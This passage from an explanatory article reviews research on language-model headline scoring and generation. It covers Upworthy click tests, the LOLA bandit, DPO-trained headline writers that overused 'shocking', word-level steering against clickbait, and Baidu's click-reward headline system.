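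More elaborate prompting closed little of the gap. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus 5.5 reached 73.7% when it reasoned at length and took a majority vote over five attempts. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, improved from 62.8% to 71.2% on the full set when each question included the ten most similar training pairs and their winners. That was still below the 74.7% reached by a far simpler method, logistic regression on numerical summaries of the headlines.

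Prompted models have improved, though. In the July 2024 version of *LOLA*, GPT-4 chose the winner in 57% of clearly separated Upworthy pairs, and in up to 64% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Swapping the winning and losing labels in those examples made no significant difference to its accuracy, which suggests that GPT-4 learned the task's format from them but little about what readers clicked. The two studies used different pairs, so the rise to Opus 5.5's 72.1% is only a rough measure of progress.

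The archive is public, and Upworthy published only the headlines its editors chose, so a language model's original training data might have included the published headlines. Jung and An gave the 8B model the first half of each of 600 headlines to complete. It completed one exactly, and it reproduced winners no better than losers. Simple memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain its results, although they didn't check whether its training data included the click counts. They didn't run the check on Opus 5.5, but any memorisation of the winners would have raised that model's score and made the gap look smaller.

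A publisher would need many of its own tests to reproduce the result. A model trained to match click shares was 77.8% accurate with a quarter of the training data, about 1,900 tests, and 84.5% accurate with half. A large newsroom might collect that many tests, but a small one would have to use data from other publishers, whose readers may have different preferences.

### Why the best scorer still misses most winners

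The accuracy of 87.4% is higher than the top-1 rate of 47% mostly because it covers only the pairs of headlines with the clearest contrasts, from tests with a significant difference. The top-1 rate also covers the other tests, and it requires the model to choose between headlines that readers liked almost equally. The top-1 task also has more options, since an Upworthy test had more than four headlines on average.

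Close results are normal at Upworthy. The July 2024 version of *LOLA* counted 140,655 pairs of headlines within Upworthy's tests, and only 28% had significantly different click rates. On those pairs, a fine-tuned Llama model picked the winner 83.4% of the time. The November 2024 version used the same base model to choose the best from all the headlines in each test, and it succeeded 46.9% of the time.

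That is almost the same top-1 rate as Jung and An's, but guessing would have scored 33% on the *LOLA* tests and only 25% on theirs, so their newer model beats chance by considerably more.

Even a model that predicted every headline's true click rate perfectly would be marked wrong on many of these choices. Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 1.0% and 1.1%, and each gets 3,000 impressions. The better headline should get three more clicks on average, but chance typically shifts the difference by about eight clicks. The worse headline would get more clicks roughly a third of the time, and the evaluation would then count the model's correct choice as a mistake.

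Picking the wrong headline loses a publisher few clicks when the two are nearly equal. But Jung and An's 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% on the third of pairs with the largest gaps in click rate and 79.8% on the third with the smallest, and even those gaps were statistically significant. Editors therefore shouldn't expect 87% accuracy on an ordinary pair of drafts.

### What prompted models get wrong about readers

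Jung and An also compared the models' choices with simple features of the headlines. The clearest error involved question marks, which had a correlation of −0.17 with winning. When they asked the untrained 8B model which headline it would click as a reader, its choices had a correlation of +0.08 with question marks, so it tended to favour a feature that readers avoided. Asking it which headline had the higher click rate didn't fix this. After training on pairs of headlines, the model's choices had a correlation of −0.17 with question marks, the same as for real clicks.

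Opus 5.5 got the direction of the question mark's effect right but gave it less than half its real weight. This may be why both models chose the Batman headline, which includes the question "What gives?"

They describe the prompted answers as reflecting stated preferences, on the theory that a model trained on human writing repeats what people say they like. This is a guess, because they didn't survey anyone. *LOLA* reports a survey in which 339 students chose the more attractive headline from pairs with clearly different click rates. Their 4,571 answers matched the real winner 51.6% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and students who read the news every day did no better. The students weren't Upworthy's audience, and they answered about a decade after the tests, but it seems that asking people to judge headlines can't replace measuring what readers do.

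Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, measured how far a language model misjudges the effect of phrasing a headline as a question. The three work at Spotify, where they study whether language models can replace human participants in experiments. They found 417 Upworthy tests in which only one of the two most-shown headlines was a question. The questions got about 12 fewer clicks per 10,000 impressions than the other headlines. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted four to five fewer, or 39% of the real effect, even after the researchers averaged ten answers for each headline.

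Persson and colleagues then used human click records to learn how to adjust the model's predictions. The best adjustments predicted a loss of seven or eight clicks, close enough to the real figure that chance could explain the difference. The researchers describe this as closing the gap, but the central estimates are still only 62% to 68% of the real effect. The adjustment also needs the human data that simulated readers were supposed to replace.

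The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the type of headline adds no information about clicks once the model's prediction and the other measured features are known. The second is that the relationship between predictions and real clicks stays the same in the new experiment. Past tests can cast doubt on both assumptions, but they can't prove them for a kind of headline that nobody has tried. Persson and colleagues conclude that such experiments still need human participants.

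Another method simulates a varied audience instead of asking for a single opinion. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) wrote ten personas loosely based on the demographics of American social media users in Upworthy's time. A language model scored every headline three times as each persona. For comparison, it also scored every headline 30 times as a generic reader, so both methods averaged 30 scores.

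The personas did worse than a generic reader. Across 188 tests with a clear winner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked it 39.1% of the time with personas and 54.8% as a generic reader. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked it 42.0% of the time with personas and 61.7% as a generic reader. When Maiorano left out the archive's faulty months, the generic reader still picked winners more often, but with Gemini it was no longer clearly better at ranking all the headlines.

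The study doesn't explain why the personas reduced accuracy, and ten other personas might do better. In a less controlled comparison using Reddit posts, using personas worked better. The results show that demographic detail can make a simulation look more realistic without making it more accurate.

GPT-4.1's 61.7% is also well above the 47% of Jung and An's best click-trained model, but this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 predicts winners better. Maiorano kept only tests in which one headline clearly beat all the others, while the 47% includes every near-tie.

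### Other audiences and later dates

All these results concern different headlines for the same story on one website. Jung and An tried three other tasks, and training on clicks didn't always give an advantage.

The first alternative was a log from Microsoft News, where each reader saw a list of headlines for different articles and clicked one. Here the model has to predict which story will interest a particular person. The 8B model, newly trained on these clicks, ranked the clicked headline first 28.9% of the time, against 21.8% for guessing. Adding up to ten headlines the reader had clicked before raised this to 38.2%. The reader's history helped far more than training on other readers' clicks: Sonnet 5.5, prompted with the same history, scored 38.6% on 3,000 new lists, compared with 38.1% for the trained model.

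Watch time was even harder to predict. Jung and An used pairs of videos that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, had inserted into users' feeds at random. The videos in each pair were similar in length, and the same person had seen both on the same day. The model had to predict which one the person watched to the end or for more than 18 seconds. Using only the captions, the trained 8B model was right 56.2% of the time. Sonnet 5.5 scored 53.5% on a smaller sample, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

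Likes were easier to predict. On 200 videos from another platform, a trained model distinguished popular videos from unpopular ones with 78% accuracy, given the title and a description of four frames. Prompting Sonnet 5.5 gave 58% accuracy.

The watch-time result matters to the clickbait dispute because publishers could avoid some of the problems with clicks by optimising for *dwell time*, how long someone stays with an item after opening it. If the text people see beforehand poorly predicts how long they will stay, a headline scorer can't help much with that. But a caption may describe a short video less fully than a headline describes an article, so this experiment can't show whether the same is true of news.

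Models that score headlines also have to work on headlines written after their training data, and the wrong evaluation can hide a failure to do so. In *Social Media Success Prediction*, Dubach built a model to predict which posts would reach 100 points on Hacker News, a link-sharing forum for programmers and entrepreneurs. Dubach measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random successful post gets a higher score than a random unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

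When Dubach split the posts randomly into training and test sets, a combination of two models had an AUC of 0.714. Several people often post about the same news within days, so a random split can put one title in the training set and a near-copy in the test set. One of the two models was good at matching these near-copies. When Dubach trained on posts up to early 2024 and tested on posts from late 2024 onwards, the AUC fell to 0.693, and the model that was good at matching near-copies contributed almost nothing.

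The scores were still useful for sorting posts. In the top-scoring tenth, 62% reached 100 points, about 1.9 times the overall rate. But the titles belonged to different stories and were not randomly assigned, so a high score may reflect an interesting subject more than good wording.

The Upworthy models seem less vulnerable to this problem. Jung and An tested only on headlines later than those in their training data. *LOLA* removed headlines from the test set that also appeared in training, and one of its models scored almost the same on a random split (46.28%) as on a split by date (46.25%). Neither study tested headlines from after April 2015, when the archive ends.

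### Letting predictions guide a live test

The LOLA algorithm combines a scorer with a test by treating the scorer's prediction as if it were evidence from earlier readers. If the scorer predicts a click rate of 1.2%, LOLA starts the headline with 1,000 imaginary impressions and 12 imaginary clicks. It then adds the impressions and clicks from real readers to these counts.

The underlying bandit algorithm, *upper confidence bound*, scores each headline with an optimistic estimate of its click rate and always shows the one with the highest score. The score is the observed click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the headline gets more impressions. Because of this bonus, a headline with little data can still be shown when another has a higher observed click rate.

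LOLA computes two such estimates after *t* impressions across the whole test. For a headline with *n* impressions and *c* clicks of its own, and a predicted click rate *m*, they are

*U*₁ = *c*/*n* + 0.08 √(log *t* / *n*)

*U*₂ = (*c* + 1,000*m*)/(*n* + 1,000) + 0.08 √(log *t* / (*n* + 1,000)).

The values 0.08 and 1,000 worked best on a separate set of Upworthy tests. The algorithm uses whichever estimate is lower.

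Suppose the headline with the predicted rate of 1.2% has received one click from 200 real impressions, and the whole test has had 1,000 impressions. The real data give a click rate of 0.5% and a bonus of 1.49 percentage points, so *U*₁ is 1.99%. Adding the imaginary readers gives 13 clicks from 1,200 impressions, or 1.08%, with a bonus of 0.61 points, so *U*₂ is 1.69%. LOLA uses *U*₂ because it is lower. The prediction has reduced the uncertainty about the headline's click rate, so LOLA uses fewer impressions for exploration.

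Taking the lower estimate protects against a scorer that badly overrates a headline. With *U*₂ alone, the imaginary clicks could keep a poor headline on the page for a long time. But *U*₁ falls as real readers ignore the headline, and the rule uses it once it drops below *U*₂. The rule protects a good headline less if the scorer underrates it, but *LOLA* argues that this is the smaller danger, since a test has several poor headlines that the scorer might overrate and only one best headline.

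The algorithm's designers compared it with three alternatives in simulations based on Upworthy's tests. One was an ordinary headline test that used the first 20% of the traffic to choose a winner, then showed it to everyone else. The others were the bandit without predictions and the fine-tuned scorer without testing.

| Impressions available per headline | Extra clicks over an ordinary test | Over the bandit alone | Over the scorer alone |
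|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% (not significant) |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With very few readers, choosing the headline the model scores highest works as well as any other method, because there isn't time to learn from clicks. As traffic grows, click data becomes more useful, and the advantage of using predictions over the plain bandit shrinks. Predictions are therefore most useful for stories that go stale quickly or never reach a large audience.

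These gains are measured against the ordinary test, which is a weak baseline at this scale. With 50 impressions per headline, it picks a winner after showing each one ten times, when most headlines won't have received a single click. Even with 1,000, it picks after about 200 showings and two or three clicks each, while Upworthy's real tests typically gave each headline more than 3,000 impressions. The simulations also treated each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. Some of the recorded differences were due to chance, so click rates varied more in the simulations than in reality, and finding the best headline gained more clicks than it would in practice.

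If a misleading headline gets the most clicks, LOLA will find it sooner than an ordinary test would. *LOLA* points out that a publisher could replace clicks with time spent on the article. The algorithm would hardly need to change, but it would need a scorer trained to predict reading time from a headline, which the Kuaishou results suggest may be difficult. Jung and An also warn that their model could be used to optimise clickbait. They didn't try using it as a reward model to train a headline-writing model, though Baidu has trained a reward model on clicks for that purpose.

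## Training a headline writer on test results: the Yale experiment

A headline scorer can only choose among existing headlines. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2026), in *Why it Works*, used Upworthy's test results to train a language model to write new ones. K. Sudhir is a professor of marketing at Yale, and the research matters commercially because firms increasingly train models this way to write headlines, email subject lines and advertisements. The latest version of the paper, retitled *From What Works to Why It Works*, draws on 23,437 tested headlines. Upworthy's archive doesn't include full articles, so the team collected their text from the web.

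### Direct preference optimisation

The team trained the model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Developers had previously trained a reward model on people's choices between texts, then used it to train a writing model. DPO skips the reward model and trains the writing model directly on pairs of texts in which people preferred one, making the preferred text more likely relative to the other.

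Sudhir's conference slides, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026), give an example of the data, an Upworthy test of two headlines for an article about the death penalty. One was "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone". The other gave the execution of innocent people as reason enough to end the death penalty, then added "But This?" The second won by 26 clicks to 19. Sudhir attributes the lead to framing, but chance could easily explain it, as calculated earlier for the same counts. DPO treats the second headline as the winner either way.

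Let *x* be the article, *y*_w the winning headline and *y*_l the losing one. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training would write headline *y* for the article, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. For each pair, DPO reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] ),

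where σ again converts any number into a probability. Here it is the probability, according to the model, that the winner beats the loser.

Before training, the model and its copy agree, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0), or 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of the "But This?" headline and halves that of the other. With β at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the number inside the brackets becomes 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14. The predicted chance of winning rises to 53.5%, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order influence the next adjustment most.

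The parameter β controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. At β = 0.1, a 61.5% preference for the winning headline requires making it almost 110 times more likely, relative to the loser, than it was before training. At β = 0.5, the required factor is only about 2.6.

### How "shocking" spread

After ordinary DPO training, the share of the model's headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary. According to Sudhir's February 2026 slides, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model overused its five most frequent words, and words outside the 500 most common almost disappeared.

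This could happen even if few of Upworthy's winning headlines contained "shocking", because DPO learns from comparisons between headlines, not from how often a word occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20,000 pairs of headlines. In 200 of them, only one headline contains "shocking", and that headline wins 123 times. Only 0.6% of all the winners would then contain the word, and a model trained just to imitate winners would use it about that often.

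DPO would learn that a headline with "shocking" beats one without it 61.5% of the time. The other 19,800 pairs can't correct this, because in each pair either both headlines use the word or neither does. If the model learns to favor the word itself, it will be more likely to use "shocking" in a headline for any article, including those where nobody tested it.

The size of the increase follows from the mathematics of DPO. If training runs to its optimum, and headlines with the word have a score advantage of δ but are otherwise no better or worse, their share changes from *p* to

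*p*′ = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*), where *k* = *e*^(δ/β).

A 61.5% win rate corresponds to δ ≈ 0.47. At β = 0.1, *k* is about 108, which would raise the share of "shocking" from 0.7% to 43%. At β = 0.5, the share would reach only 1.8%. A modest advantage can therefore be enough to make a rare word common when β is low. This calculation doesn't reconstruct what happened at Yale, because real training stops before the optimum and "shocking" appears alongside other words that affect clicks.

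Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong, but their theorem covers any trait of a text. Training to the optimum makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with *e*^(score/β) among the original model's outputs. Because the exponential gives great weight to very high scores, a trait can spread even if texts with it score worse on average, provided a few of them score extremely well.

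They also point out that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. Something in the Upworthy comparisons must have favoured "shocking" or the headlines that contained it. This may have been a real effect on readers or chance, since a rare word appears in few pairs.

Even if "shocking" does increase clicks, that wouldn't justify using it in nearly half of all headlines. Upworthy tested its headlines when most others didn't contain the word. If it worked by standing out, it would lose that advantage once it became common, and a model trained with DPO on a fixed set of old tests can't learn this.

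### Teaching the model why headlines won

*From What Works to Why It Works* attributes the problem to training on outcomes alone, which teaches a model which headlines performed well but not why. To fix this, the team finds reasons why the winning headlines won and gives them to the model during training.

The researchers first show a small batch of headline pairs to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering, and ask why the winners won. For the death-penalty pair, it might propose that the winning headline raised a question answered only in the article. The researchers expect some of these reasons to be wrong, so they test each one on the full training data to see whether using it improves the headlines a model generates. They then search for the best combination of reasons, because two good ones may largely duplicate each other.

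The surviving reasons form a block of text, *K*, that the writer receives while it trains on the headline pairs. They include leaving a curiosity gap, framing the story around a protagonist, and adding details relevant to the audience. The probability of writing headline *y* for article *x* changes from π(*y* | *x*) to π(*y* | *x*, *K*), so it depends on the reasons as well as the article.

β limits how far training can move the model, while *K* is meant to limit the direction in which it moves. Without reasons, a recurring word is one of the easiest patterns for a model to learn. A model told to build the headline around a person can follow that advice in thousands of ways, with different words for each article. Sudhir compares the reasons to a regulariser, a standard way to stop a model from fitting quirks of its training data.

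Compared with ordinary DPO, this training reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the narrowing of vocabulary, although the researchers didn't target them directly. The gains were largest when training data were scarce. In Sudhir's slides, the method did much better than ordinary DPO on engagement when trained on only a quarter of the tests. This would make it most useful to smaller publishers, since Jung and An's click-trained scorer lost almost nine points of accuracy when they cut its data by the same proportion.

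Whether the remedy works depends on which reasons are kept, because a reason can itself encourage clickbait. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes another system that generates hypotheses about winning headlines. One hypothesis was that words such as "secret", "never told" and "shocking" make a headline more likely to win. The paper's example is "There's A Secret That These People Keep Every Day They Go To Work". Adding that hypothesis to *K* would encourage the habit that the Yale team wanted to prevent.

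Their list also includes curiosity gaps, which count as clickbait under Mordecki and colleagues' definition. The reported reduction is therefore easiest to accept for exaggerated language, because a model could stop using "shocking" and still write headlines that leave out each story's main fact.

### Why not just penalise clickbait?

The obvious alternative is to subtract points for clickbait during training. The Yale team tried this, along with reasons supplied by human experts, reasons from a language model that hadn't seen the test results, and four other methods of generating hypotheses. None improved every measure at once. The penalty may still have reduced clickbait, since a penalty that made headlines less sensational but also less appealing wouldn't improve every measure either.

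Experiments on chatbots suggest one way a penalty can go wrong. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to score highly with a reward model, with points deducted for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred when the researchers trained it without the length penalty, so the penalty caused them.

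Lamparth and colleagues explain that superficial features tend to be correlated. When a penalty stops one from raising the score, the model learns to use another that still does. A headline writer penalised for "shocking" might switch to "heartbreaking", or to a vague "this", if the penalty didn't cover those.

Checking the corrected reward on old examples can miss the problem, because the new bias appears only in what the trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. They recommend examining the trained model's own output for several features at once. The Yale team measured several features of the generated headlines, which makes their result more convincing than a fall in clickbait alone would be, but it can't rule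 out a shift to a feature they didn't measure.

### What the evaluators' choices show

Human evaluators preferred headlines from the model trained with reasons 38% of the time, and headlines from ordinary DPO 31.5% of the time (p < 0.001). They favoured neither in the remaining 30.5% of judgements. When they did have a preference, they chose the model trained with reasons about 55% of the time. Its advantage is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

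It also measures what people say they prefer, although the model was trained on Upworthy's data to learn from what people do. When *LOLA*'s student volunteers chose the more attractive of two Upworthy headlines, they picked the real winner no more often than chance. People may dislike clickbait but click it anyway, so evaluators could prefer the calmer model even if its headlines got fewer clicks.

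Asking people to evaluate headlines may also change how they read. *Reading dies in complexity* found that ordinary readers chose simpler headlines, while journalists showed no such preference and remembered both kinds well. The paper suggests that journalists read more thoroughly. An evaluator who compares headlines carefully may read more like a journalist than like someone scrolling through a feed.

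In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), one of the Spotify researchers who studied simulated readers, addresses the general problem of replacing live tests with offline scores. Schultzberg argues that a team needs to know whether changes that raise the score also tend to raise the real outcome, and that a score's agreement with human judgement isn't enough. Across 183 comparisons from the Upworthy archive, the relationship between changes in the score and changes in the outcome was weak, even though both were measured precisely. Under Schultzberg's decision rule, which can lead to approving a change, rejecting it or running a live test, the result was a live test every time.

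The paper also shows that a language model used as a judge can get the direction of an effect wrong if it is more accurate about one version than the other. Human evaluators could make a similar mistake if they penalized the word "shocking" more than readers do when deciding whether to click.

Meta has run the kind of live test that could settle the question about clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisements (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They trained a reward model on pairs of past advertisements with the same image and target audience but different text, then trained AdLlama to score highly with it. AdLlama tended to write too much, so they added a length penalty.

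A ten-week experiment in 2024 randomly assigned almost 35,000 American advertisers to either AdLlama, which was trained on click records, or a model trained to imitate well-written advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7% higher (p = 0.03). They could edit or ignore its suggestions. They also created 18.5% more ad variations, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the gain may have come from the number of variations rather than better wording. Still, the experiment shows that training a writing model on click records can increase clicks from real users.

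A live test of the Yale models would show whether the reasons gained or lost clicks. If the aim is to serve readers, the evaluators' stated preferences would still matter, even when readers clicked on a different headline. Those preferences are weaker evidence about deception, which an evaluator can't detect without also reading the article.

### Steering a writer word by word

Aperstein and colleagues instead left the language model's parameters unchanged and influenced its choice of each word as it rewrote a headline. They used no click records and tried to make headlines livelier without learning from an audience.

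Their starting point was a method called FUDGE. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a small model to read the beginning of a text and predict whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. The language model proposes possible next words, and FUDGE multiplies the probability of each by the predicted chance that the finished text will have the attribute:

P(next word | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far, next word) × P(next word | text so far).

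Because the small model looks ahead, it can favour a word that isn't itself formal but is likely to lead to a formal sentence. Yang and Klein had the guided language model complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. It met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, while the unguided model never did.

Aperstein and colleagues used two such guides. One estimates how strongly the text so far uses devices such as curiosity, exaggeration or provocative questions, and the user chooses which of these to encourage. The other estimates the probability that the text is clickbait. The score for a possible next word *w* is

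log *p*(*w*) + λ₊*E*(*w*) − λ₋*C*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the language model's own probability, *E*(*w*) is the score for the chosen devices and *C*(*w*) is the estimated probability of clickbait. In their examples, λ₊ was 0.5 and λ₋ was either 0 or 1.

Suppose a headline begins "The White House budget chief", and the language model gives the next word a 30% probability of being "expects" and 10% of being "reveals". Let *E* be 0.2 for "expects" and 0.8 for "reveals", and let *C* be 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. The language model's probabilities alone put "expects" ahead by 3 to 1. Encouraging the devices reduces this ratio to 2.2 to 1, and adding the clickbait penalty raises it to about 4 to 1.

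The penalty is rather weak. *C* is a probability and can't exceed 1, so with λ₋ = 1 the penalty can reduce the odds of one word against another by a factor of at most 2.7. FUDGE multiplies instead, so it would practically rule out a word that was almost certain to lead to clickbait.

A more serious problem is that the clickbait in the training data was written by a language model. Aperstein and colleagues took neutral Reuters headlines and asked GPT-4o mini to write one clickbait version of each, using up to three devices. They trained both guides on these headlines and all their partial versions. The clickbait guide had an AUC above 0.99 on new examples of the same kind. But a model could achieve this by learning to distinguish Reuters' style from GPT-4o mini's, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise clickbait written by people.

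The data also contained no headlines that were engaging without being clickbait. The guide that encourages curiosity learned to do so from clickbait headlines, which the other guide learned to penalise. The system therefore has to find acceptable headlines by balancing the two guides.

Aperstein and colleagues present five rewrites with and without the clickbait penalty. They consider the penalised versions more restrained and informative, but the examples are mixed. One neutral headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. The rewrite without the penalty was a question about what was behind the "$450 Million Investment". The penalised version was "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the amount and hints at a scandal. For a story about Apple and encryption policy, the penalised version added "Behind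 Closed Doors" and "Encryption Secrets". For a story about Arctic drilling, the penalty did shorten an overwrought headline, but neither version mentioned drilling.

The researchers didn't test the headlines on readers, and they leave human judgements and engagement data to future work. They still conclude that optimising for engagement doesn't inevitably produce clickbait, and that clickbait appears when there are no constraints against it. Five examples can't establish that, especially when the constrained versions include the Lockheed headline.

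The scoring formula also has no term for faithfulness to the article. Both guides take only the headline as input, so they can detect the dramatic wording of "at What Cost to Taxpayers?" but not whether the article discusses the cost. That requires comparing the headline with its article, as Baidu did when it trained a headline writer for its news feed.

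## Baidu's headline generator in a live news feed

The Chinese search company Baidu has tested a headline writer trained with a click-based reward model in its feed of articles and short videos, which has about 100 million daily users. The system, described by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, writes several headlines for each item and picks one for each user. The researchers argue that no single headline suits everyone, since one reader may want the facts of a story while another responds to its emotional side. They also argue that a model trained to write the one best headline tends to write something bland.

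### Writing and scoring the candidates

Suppose the feed carries the Reuters story from earlier, "Switzerland urges voters to keep the fee for public broadcasters". Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, generates the headlines. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 30,000 examples to produce a whole list of headlines at once. This takes less computation than running the model several times, and separate runs tend to return near-copies. For this story, the list might include "Why Switzerland wants voters to keep the broadcasting fee", "Switzerland has one request for its voters" and "Switzerland begs voters to save public broadcasting from ruin".

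A reward model then scores each headline. It combines a numerical representation of the text with surface features such as length and the density of punctuation. Its training data were 8 million pairs from Baidu's logs in which one headline, *y*_w, had a significantly higher click rate than the other, *y*_l. If *r* is the model's score, training reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*y*_w) − *r*(*y*_l)).

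The loss is small when the model scores the more-clicked headline well above the other. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the model gives the winner a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so they can rank headlines but aren't click rates. Chen and colleagues don't say whether Baidu assigned readers to the headlines at random, as Upworthy did. If it didn't, some headlines may have won because they ran at a better time.

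The writer's goal includes more than clicks. Each headline *y* on the list earns

*U*(*y*) = *r*_click + λ₁*r*_length + λ₂*r*_faithful + λ₃*r*_new.

Here *r*_click is the reward model's score with extreme values capped, and *r*_length depends on the headline's length. A checking model sets *r*_faithful to 1 if it classifies the headline as safe and consistent with the item, and to a penalty otherwise. *r*_new measures how many characters differ from the original headline, so it is zero for a copy.

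Chen and colleagues call faithfulness a "hard constraint", but in this formula it is one term in a weighted sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "Why" headline scores 1 for clicks and 1 for passing the faithfulness check, while the "begs" headline scores 3 for clicks and −1 for failing it. If the faithfulness weight, λ₂, is 0.5, the totals for these two terms are 1.5 and 2.5, so the misleading headline scores higher. If λ₂ is 2, the totals are 3 and 1. Because the click score is capped, a large enough weight would make faithfulness decisive, but the paper doesn't report the weight.

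The reward for a list *Y* of *K* headlines is their average, plus a bonus for variety:

*R*(*Y*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ *U*(*y*ₖ) + *b*(1 − Red(*Y*)).

Red(*Y*), the redundancy, is the number of distinct characters that appear in every headline divided by the number that appear in at least one, and *b* sets the size of the bonus. The redundancy measure is crude, because nine identical headlines and a tenth that shares no characters with them would score zero.

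Finally, the writer produces several lists for the same item, and training makes the lists with above-average rewards more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that this competition itself forces the headlines to differ, but their results suggest that the bonus causes most of the variety. Without it, a standard measure of repetition rose from 9.9 to 19.7, slightly worse than before this stage of training.

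### Thompson sampling

The new headlines next compete with the original in front of readers. Baidu's method is *Thompson sampling*, a bandit algorithm that represents its uncertainty about each headline's click rate as a probability distribution. For a headline's click rate θ, the distribution is

θ ~ Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + impressions − clicks).

Each headline has a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and narrows as the headline accumulates impressions. For each reader, the algorithm draws a random value from every headline's distribution and shows the headline with the highest value.

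Suppose two headlines are competing. The original has 10 clicks from 1,000 impressions, and the "Why" headline has 15 from 1,000. Their distributions are Beta(11, 991) and Beta(16, 986), which centre on about 1.1% and 1.6% but overlap. For one reader the draws might be 1.0% and 1.7%, so that reader sees the "Why" headline. For the next they might be 1.4% and 1.2%, so that reader sees the original. Over many readers, the "Why" headline has the higher draw about 84% of the time. If both kept the same click rates until each had 10,000 impressions, that share would rise to 99.9%.

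The algorithm therefore keeps testing a headline only while it has a realistic chance of being the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three options, which the algorithm chooses about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. It almost never chooses the second because more data about that option would be very unlikely to change the decision.

A headline with no impressions starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The average of this distribution is 50%, far too high for a headline, and even if nobody clicks, it takes 98 impressions to fall to 1%. LOLA avoids many of these extra impressions by starting from the scorer's prediction, while Baidu's formula discards the reward model's score once the test begins. A feed of Baidu's size can spare the impressions more easily than a small publisher can.

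Baidu also limits how long a test runs. Every candidate gets a minimum number of impressions, then leaves the test once the data show with enough confidence that it is better or worse than the original, or once it reaches a maximum.

Yahoo's researchers had already adapted this method for a busy page. In *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) updated the distributions every five minutes, because updating them after each click would have overloaded Yahoo's systems. In simulations based on Yahoo's front page, this brought 3.69% more clicks than showing all the headlines equally often for an hour and then showing only the winner. That first hour accounted for 24% of all impressions. The winners' click rates also differed by 12% on average between the test and afterwards, which is a reason not to pick a winner too early.

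### Picking a headline for each user

Once there is enough data on the headlines, a neural network replaces the bandit. It predicts how likely a particular user is to click each headline, and the feed shows the one with the highest probability. Its inputs include the user's age, gender, education and estimated spending level, along with the last 20 tags describing the user's interests. Two people who open the feed at the same moment can therefore see the Swiss story under different headlines.

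Neither the bandit nor this ranker has a term for faithfulness, so both would favour the "begs" headline if the generator still produced it after training and it attracted clicks. The faithfulness term used in training makes such headlines rarer on the list, but the later steps select only for clicks.

### What happened in the live feed

Chen and colleagues compared four versions of the system with the original headlines.

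| Version | CTR | Effective impressions | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer trained to imitate high-click headlines | −1.50% | not reported | not reported |
| The same writer, with a bandit | +1.37% | +0.18% | +0.33% |
| Writer trained on the combined reward, with a bandit | +2.28% | +0.53% | +0.60% |
| Full system, with the ranker | +2.57% | +0.79% | +0.87% |

These appear to be relative changes, so a click rate of 10% would rise to about 10.26% under the full system. The paper doesn't include error bars or the length of the test.

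The first version replaced the original headlines with ones from a model trained only to imitate successful headlines, and clicks fell. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to safe, repetitive wording, though they didn't test that explanation. Adding a bandit algorithm turned the loss into a gain, a swing of 2.87 percentage points. This may be partly because the bandit can still choose the original headline, so a bad rewrite does little lasting damage.

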